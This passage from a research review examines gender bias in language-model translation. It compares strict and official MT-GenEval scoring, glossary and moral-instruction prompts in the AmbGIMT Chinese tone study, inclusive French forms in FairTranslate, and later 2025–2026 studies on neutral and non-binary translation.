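Even with the gender stated, 27.1% of the translations in the contextual subset failed the strict test, from 18.1% in Spanish to 35.2% in Russian. Missing information can't explain these failures. Some must be real errors, in which the model kept its default gender or made only some of the words agree. Others are acceptable translations that the scoring rejects.

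The study reports both strict accuracy and MT-GenEval's official score for the counterfactual subset. Under the official score, a translation fails only if it contains a wrong-gender word. Comparing the two scores lets us divide the translations into three groups and gives an idea of how many fall into each.

| Words in the translation | No added help | Gender restated |
|---|---|---|
| A correct-gender word and no wrong-gender word | 59.2% | 65.2% |
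| Neither | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| A wrong-gender word | 27.2% | 20.7% |

Restating the gender reduced the number of translations with a wrong-gender word by almost a quarter. The middle group stayed about the same size and makes up two-fifths of the remaining failures, although none of its translations contain a wrong-gender word.

The middle group includes neutral wording and synonyms that the reference doesn't use. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a Spanish translation might have *maestra* for "professor" where the reference has *profesora*.

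On another test, Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge translations in which no gendered word matched a reference. Its judgments agreed with human ones 93% of the time. The model rated the gender correct in 79.9% of these translations into Spanish by ChatGPT and 64.8% of those by Llama 2. If similar shares of the middle group above are correct, accuracy with the gender restated is about 75%, not 65.2%. This estimate is rough because it applies rates from other models and sentences.

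The results from Jauregi Unanue and colleagues suggest the same. Claude's 93.6% excludes translations that the scoring couldn't classify. Under their strict version of the score, Claude falls to 61.2%, and a much smaller translation model, retrained to respond to a gender tag, falls from 94.0% to 67.3%. The similar drop in two such different systems suggests that much of it comes from the scoring. But some of the unclassified translations are wrong because they mix masculine and feminine forms.

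The third group in the table also contains false alarms, such as a French article that belongs to a date. The scoring may explain some of the variation between languages. Currey and colleagues compared the official score with human judgements in 2022 and found the highest agreement for Spanish, French and Portuguese. These are also the three languages with the highest accuracy when the gender is stated.

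### A fairer experiment

A fair test would give the model the same information in every condition by including the paragraph in each prompt. In one condition the model would translate immediately, and in another it would first write down each person's gender and the words that reveal it. Comparing the two would show what an explicit statement of gender adds when the model has to find the gender itself.

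Two more prompts would separate the remaining effects. One would give both the paragraph and the correct gender, to show how many errors come from misreading the paragraph. The other would give only the correct gender, to show whether context still helps once the gender is known. Lee and colleagues tested versions of the first three prompts, but they used models that have since been replaced and included worked examples in only some conditions.

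The researchers would need to keep the model's written statements to distinguish a wrong inference from a correct one that the model didn't follow in its translation. People should also judge the translations that word matching can't classify.

The passages would have to be harder than those in MT-GenEval's contextual subset. Some should include both a man and a woman, so that finding a pronoun isn't enough to determine a particular person's gender. Others should contain no gender cue, because a model required to state a gender may output one without evidence, when the correct answer is that the text doesn't specify it.

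## Constraints in prompts, non-binary identities and negative wording

Telling a system that the doctor is a woman works because Spanish has the word *doctora*. The method helps less when the doctor is non-binary, because Spanish has no established third form for a constraint to require. A translation can also describe someone more harshly than the original did, even when every gendered ending is correct.

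In *Beyond Binary Gender*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied tone in English-to-Chinese translation and compared a lexical constraint with a moral instruction. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) used a similar set of prompts to elicit inclusive forms in French. Newer models have replaced the ones used in both studies, but no later work appears to have repeated either comparison.

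### A test of tone in Chinese

Chinese nouns and adjectives don't change with gender, so agreement errors can't obscure differences in tone. Chen and colleagues built their test set, AmbGIMT, around words that can be kind or harsh depending on the context. "Cunning", for example, can mean clever or deceitful.

1. The researchers collected 703 words for describing people from a website for learners of English. They kept 384 that were neither strongly positive nor strongly negative.
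2. They took 538 sentences containing these words from a dictionary's examples and had GPT-3.5 write another 2,578.
3. They made each sentence about "the person" and "they", and hired translators to put it into Chinese.
4. A program then replaced "the person" with 13 other descriptions, which gave 14 versions of every sentence.

"The person is tenacious. They never give up" therefore also appears as "The trans man is tenacious. He never gives up."

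Besides the person, the man and the woman, the set has eleven identities, which Chen and colleagues call the non-binary group. The name is misleading because the group includes cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth, as well as trans men, trans women, gay men and lesbians, most of whom are men or women.

Three small language models (Llama 2, Mistral and MiniCPM) and the translation model NLLB-200 translated the sentences.

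### The Emotional Attitude Score

To measure tone, an alignment program finds the Chinese translation of the chosen word, and a language model rates both the English and the Chinese word. The rating depends on how readily the model answers "Yes" to two questions:

score = log P(Yes | "Is [word] a positive word?") − log P(Yes | "Is [word] a negative word?")

P is the probability the model gives to "Yes". Suppose, with invented figures, that P is 0.50 when the model treats "cunning" as a positive word and 0.40 when it treats it as a negative one. Using natural logarithms, the score is log 0.50 − log 0.40 = 0.22. For the Chinese *jizhi* ("quick-witted"), the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.10, giving a score of 2.08, while for *jiaohua* ("sly") they might be reversed, giving −2.08.

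A word has turned negative if it scores above 0.2 in English and below −0.2 in Chinese. It has turned positive if the reverse happens. Chen and colleagues combine the two changes in a shift bias rate:

shift bias rate = (turned positive for men and women − turned positive for the others) + (turned negative for the others − turned negative for men and women)

A rate above zero means the eleven other identities fared worse than men and women. If 6% of words turned positive for men and women and 4% for the others, while 5% turned negative for men and women and 8% for the others, the rate would be (6 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 5.

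### Results without added help

Chen and colleagues measured quality with COMET, using the hired translators' versions as references. The first two columns show averages across the four models. GPT-4o's figures appear to come from the sentences generated by GPT-3.5.

| Identity | Dictionary sentences | GPT-3.5's sentences | GPT-3.5's sentences, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 82.5 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
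| Man | 82.1 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| Woman | 81.3 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Lesbian | 76.5 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Bisexual | 76.5 | 79.1 | 88.8 |
| Trans woman | 76.1 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| Transgender | 76.0 | 81.2 | 84.9 |
| Trans man | 74.6 | 80.6 | 86.9 |
| Queer | 73.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Gay | 72.4 | 75.2 | 84.8 |
| Genderqueer | 72.1 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Cisgender | 69.8 | 73.1 | 84.5 |
| Intersex | 69.2 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
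| Androgynous | 65.0 | 70.1 | 74.1 |

On the dictionary sentences, the last five identities scored about 9 to 17 points below men and women. Prejudice against a minority can't explain the low score for "cisgender", since most people are cisgender. A likelier cause is that the program put each label directly after "the", which produced ordinary phrases such as "the lesbian" but also odd ones such as "the cisgender" and "the androgynous". The models often left such words out of the translation.

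GPT-4o performed much better. It scored about 4 points lower for "cisgender" than for men and women, while the older models scored almost 13 points lower on average. Its score for "androgynous" was still 14 points lower.

The wording was also somewhat harsher for the eleven identities. The shift bias rate on the dictionary sentences was 5.03 for Llama 2, 3.42 for NLLB-200, 2.89 for MiniCPM and 1.25 for GPT-4o. The rate is the sum of two differences, not a share of words, although Chen and colleagues describe the highest figure as 5.03% of words being more negative. Mistral's rate was −0.71, which means little because Mistral often copied the English word into the Chinese sentence, leaving no translation to score.

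Two examples from MiniCPM illustrate the change. It translated "painfully shy" into Chinese as "very shy" when the sentence described a woman's teenage years, but as shyness that caused pain when the sentence described a gay person's. It also translated a "gruff" response as hoarse when it came from a man and as brutal when it came from a transgender person.

### A glossary and a moral instruction

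Chen and colleagues considered two possible causes of the models' bias, a lack of moral guidance and a lack of vocabulary for certain identities. They wrote a prompt to address each. The moral instruction was "You are a translation without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly." The lexical constraint was a glossary that began "There are some keyword translations from English to Chinese" and gave the Chinese for the eleven labels, such as *kua xingbie* for "transgender".

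The quality figures below are averages across the three language models, and the tone figures are for Llama 2 alone. The spread is the standard deviation of COMET scores across identities, so a lower spread means more equal quality.

| Added to the prompt | COMET | Spread | Attitude score, men and women | Attitude score, eleven others | Shift bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.3 | 6.5 | 0.251 | 0.162 | 5.03 |
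| Moral instruction | 75.1 | 6.7 | 0.324 | 0.186 | 6.49 |
| Glossary | 79.1 | 3.7 | 0.323 | 0.342 | −0.34 |
| Both | 79.3 | 3.6 | 0.303 | 0.335 | −0.74 |

The glossary did much better than the moral instruction on both quality and tone. It raised COMET by 4.8 points and brought the shift bias rate to about zero. The moral instruction raised COMET by less than a point. It made the wording more positive for everyone, but three times as much for men and women as for the others, which widened the gap in tone.

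The glossary supplied the same words for the identities as the reference translations, so some of the gain in quality was guaranteed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the quality comparison unfair. The tone comparison is sounder because the glossary contained no translation of "gruff" or "cunning".

The moral instruction's effect on tone may have little to do with morality. For men and women, the glossary raised the attitude score by almost as much as the instruction did (0.072 against 0.073), although it has no entry for "man" or "woman". Perhaps any extra text makes Llama 2's wording a little warmer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the prompt would have tested this.

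Some bias remained with the glossary. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the spread in quality between identities was still more than 4 points. Chen and colleagues report tone only for the eleven identities together, so a kinder tone towards one identity could hide a harsher tone towards another.

### How a glossary could improve the tone

The glossary removed the measured bias in attitude even though it gave no guidance about attitude. An unfamiliar label may have disrupted the translation of the whole sentence. "Painfully shy" means very shy, and translating "painfully" literally is the kind of mistake a model makes in any difficult sentence. Once the glossary covered the label, the model could translate the rest normally.

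The choice of label may also influence the words around it. In the "gruff" example, MiniCPM's translation used *bianxingren* for the person, which refers to a change of sex. The glossary's term, *kua xingbie*, has no such reference and may appear alongside different words in Chinese text, so the model could have learned a harsher vocabulary for one term than for the other.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding rare but uncontroversial descriptions of people, such as "the philatelist". If the wording became harsher for these too, unfamiliar words would be the main cause.

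### Inclusive forms in French

A glossary entry is enough to translate an identity term into Chinese, but in French several words in the sentence must change, and writers don't agree on the forms. An engineer of unspecified or non-binary gender may be written as *ingénieur.e*, *ingénieur·e* or *ingénieur/e*, and the pronoun *iel* combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she").

FairTranslate has 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, and every sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French version, for 2,418 in total. "This dietitian is known for", followed later by "their patients", becomes *Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e pour*. Jourdan and colleagues tested four prompts:

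- a plain request for a translation
- the same request with Chen and colleagues' moral instruction, almost word for word
- the request with a linguistic instruction, which listed forms such as *iel*, *lea* and *un·e* "to be applied only if explicitly requested"
- the request with both instructions

The linguistic instruction also required the ordinary masculine or feminine in all other cases. Jourdan and colleagues added this because the models tended to make every sentence neutral once the prompt mentioned inclusive forms. The models could evidently write these forms but had more trouble determining when to use them.

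The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The second column shows how many translations of the 806 sentences with an inclusive reference contain at least one inclusive form.

| Prompt | Translations with an inclusive form | BLEU, feminine | BLEU, masculine | BLEU, inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 51.44 | 55.86 | 45.27 |
| Moral | 19 | 45.02 | 50.40 | 43.87 |
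| Linguistic | 12 | 51.40 | 55.32 | 45.28 |
| Both | 86 | 50.57 | 55.27 | 45.94 |

With both instructions, Gemma 2 used an inclusive form in 49 sentences, Llama 3.1 in 42 and Mistral in only 2. In both Llama models, the combined prompt produced more than twice as many inclusive forms as the two separate prompts added together. The linguistic instruction limited inclusive forms to cases where they were explicitly requested, and the moral instruction may have served as that request. A moral instruction could therefore be useful in French when another instruction specifies which forms to use, even though it had little effect in Chinese.

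The best result, 86 out of 806, is less than 11%, but the test somewhat understates the models' performance. In five of the 13 sentences for each occupation, the English has no gender cue. For example, "An engineer works at an industrial site" has masculine, feminine and inclusive reference translations, and nothing in the sentence indicates which one the researchers want. The English calls for an inclusive form in the other 496 sentences. If all 86 were among these, the share would be 17%.

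However, a sentence with one inclusive form can still contain gendered words. Llama 3.3 never used an inclusive form for an occupation, so its 86 sentences presumably combine an inclusive article or pronoun with a masculine or feminine job title.

The extra instructions in the combined prompt also lowered BLEU for masculine and feminine sentences in all four models, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Part of this drop follows from the evaluation design, because when three references share one English sentence, an inclusive translation matches one of them better and the other two worse. But in Mistral and Llama 3.3 the instructions also reduced the share of occupations in the feminine, so a user who adds a general request for inclusive language may get fewer feminine forms for women.

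### When "they" becomes a plural

French inclusive forms are recent and rare in training data, but this explains only part of the failure. Jourdan and colleagues examined 246 sentences in which "they" refers to one person. Gemma 2 mostly translated it as *ils*, the masculine plural. Even with the extra instructions, nearly half of its translations were plural. Only a few of the sentences can also be read as plural.

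*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret "they", distinguishes three uses. The plural refers to a group, the generic singular to anyone who fits a description ("any expert"), and the specific singular to a particular person. The specific singular covers both a lawyer whose gender the listener doesn't know and a non-binary person. So even if a system recognises the singular, the pronoun alone doesn't show whether the translation should avoid gender or use a form such as *iel* that marks a non-binary identity. A lexical constraint could supply this information.

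In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested the same problem in Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. They had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, an open model with 9 billion parameters, translate sentences with and without "their", such as "The assistant finished their work" and "The assistant finished the work". In Greek, German and Spanish, adding "their" produced almost no gender-neutral translations. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes translated the singular "firefighter" as a plural.

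In Dutch, adding "their" led to far fewer neutral translations from three of the four systems, although the word should have kept the gender open. Most Dutch job titles are neutral, and without the pronoun 60% to 75% of the translations were too. With it, the neutral share was 70% for GPT-4o but at most 17% for the other three systems, which often wrote *zijn werk* ("his work").

### Asking for every version

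For the 30 sentences without "their", Hackenbuchner and colleagues also asked for a translation with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender". Unlike a moral instruction, this request specifies what the output should contain, but it isn't a lexical constraint because it doesn't give anyone's gender.

| GPT-4o's alternatives | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations per sentence | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
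| Masculine | 47% | 29% | 43% | 7% |
| Feminine | 50% | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| Neutral or inclusive | 2% | 17% | 8% | 54% |

When asked only for a translation, GPT-4o used the masculine in about 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish sentences. The request brought masculine and feminine close to balance in all three languages and added some neutral versions in German and Spanish. The Greek translations were still almost entirely masculine or feminine, leaving hardly any suitable options for a non-binary person.

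The alternatives followed no consistent system, and some differed in wording unrelated to gender. EuroLLM's responses contained praise for the user's awareness of gender but few usable translations. The method therefore depends on a capable model, and the evidence that it works comes from one model and 30 sentences.

### Does a low attitude score mean hostility?

Chen and colleagues checked their attitude score against human judgement. Three students compared 100 pairs of words and decided which word in each pair was more positive, or whether the two were about equal. The scores agreed closely with the students' judgements. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.87 depending on the model that did the rating.

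This shows that the score can rank words, but using it to measure bias requires more. The students apparently judged English words in isolation, while the bias results depend on Chinese words in translations. The check also treated two words as about equal if their scores differed by less than 1. In the bias results, a word can turn negative by moving only 0.42, from 0.21 to −0.21, so some of the shifts may be too small for the students to have noticed.

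Llama 2's average scores for the two groups differed by 0.09. This gap could come from many tiny differences or from a few insulting translations, which would matter very differently to the people described. The shift bias rate doesn't show which is the case, because it ignores words that are already negative in English. If "gruff" scores below zero, translating it as a word that means "brutal" doesn't count as turning negative.

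A word's score also leaves out the rest of the sentence. "Painfully" would score badly in Chinese even when the sentence invites sympathy. A translation could insult someone through the label itself without affecting the score, which is based only on the description.

Other measures of tone share this difficulty. Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, had 14 models complete English sentences such as "The transgender employee should work as a". They rated the completions for sentiment, toxicity and regard (the respect shown to a group). GPT-4o's completions had the least positive sentiment for queer people, but the closed models, including GPT-4o, did worst on toxicity for people with no label. A researcher who measured only sentiment could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who measured only toxicity.

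Sosto and colleagues also separated people with no label from those with a majority label, such as "heterosexual" or "cisgender". Labelled people tended to get less favourable completions than unlabelled ones, whether the label was a majority or minority one. AmbGIMT can't show this effect in tone because it groups "cisgender" with "transgender". Comparing those two would test hostility better than comparing "transgender" with "woman".

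People from the groups concerned could judge directly whether a translation demeans them. *Queer NLP* (2026), a survey of language technology research on queer people, finds that studies rarely involve them and rarely cover languages other than English.

### Can BLEU judge inclusive forms?

BLEU is a poor guide to whether a translation is inclusive. With both instructions, Llama 3.3 used inclusive forms in 86 sentences, up from none, but its BLEU score against the inclusive references rose by only 0.67 points. With the moral instruction alone, it used them in 19 sentences, but the score fell by 1.40 points. Only a few words in each French sentence carry gender, so BLEU mostly reflects the rest of the wording. It can also penalise *ingénieur·e* when the reference has *ingénieur.e*.

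COMET tolerates differences in wording better than BLEU, but Jourdan and colleagues note that it can also overlook errors in gender agreement. Both metrics still help detect damage to the translation as a whole. Under the moral instruction, Llama 3.3 lost 5 to 6 BLEU points and about 2 COMET points on masculine and feminine sentences, so the loss probably went beyond a few unmatched word endings.

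Automatic quality scores can also be gender-biased. *FairQE* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this bias, in which language models produce versions of a translation that differ only in the gendered words.

Counting inclusive forms is more direct, if the list of forms is complete. The linguistic instruction recommended a raised dot, as in *un·e*, but the forms Jourdan and colleagues list for their count have a full stop, as in *un.e*. They also published a dictionary of alternative spellings, but if the count didn't use it, the real numbers are higher.

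Hackenbuchner and colleagues rejected BLEU and labelled every translation by hand. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed closely with the human labels on DeepL's Greek translations, with a kappa of 0.85. For Dutch, the average kappa was 0.14 because GPT-4o labelled most of the neutral job titles masculine, which shows that an automatic judge can reproduce the masculine default it is supposed to detect.

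### Evidence from 2026

Manna and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that state-of-the-art systems still struggle with neutral and non-binary translation, citing two studies from 2025, one of them GENDEROUS. Their own experiments cover only men and women.

The closest new test is Lardelli's *From Binary Defaults to Contextual Bias* (2026). Between November 2025 and March 2026, twelve translation students in Padua used systems of their choice to translate passages from a German novel into Italian. The main character, Delia, uses the German pronouns *dey* and *demm*. Lardelli analysed 16 translations of one passage, produced with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and 12 translations of another, produced with conventional systems, mostly DeepL.

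Eleven of the twelve students asked the language models for gender-inclusive or neutral language, but the models still referred to Delia as female in 32.9% of the places Lardelli examined, and never as male. The conventional systems referred to Delia as female in 29.2% of places and as male in 11.5%, sometimes switching within the passage. The two passages differ, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

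Lardelli attributes the feminine forms to the context. Delia is usually a woman's name, and the passage describes a romance with a character called Ava. These cues seem to have outweighed both the pronoun and the request for inclusive language. The errors were most common in object pronouns, where the models used a feminine form in 48 of 75 cases.

When the models did try inclusive forms, they often produced words that don't work in Italian. One wrote *fumator\*a* for "smoker", with an asterisk to leave the gender unspecified, followed by a feminine ending. Others combined German and Italian to invent the pronouns *ley* and *lem*. The models did better when they avoided the need for such forms, for example by leaving out the subject pronoun, as Italian allows, or by writing "a person who smoked".

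The sample is small, and one researcher did all the labelling. None of the students told the model which Italian forms to use for Delia, and only one explained that Delia uses a newly coined pronoun, so the experiment tested general requests rather than lexical constraints. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that specifying the forms would help. In Italian, though, the user would have to specify much more than a glossary entry, including an article, noun and adjective endings, and separate direct and indirect object pronouns.
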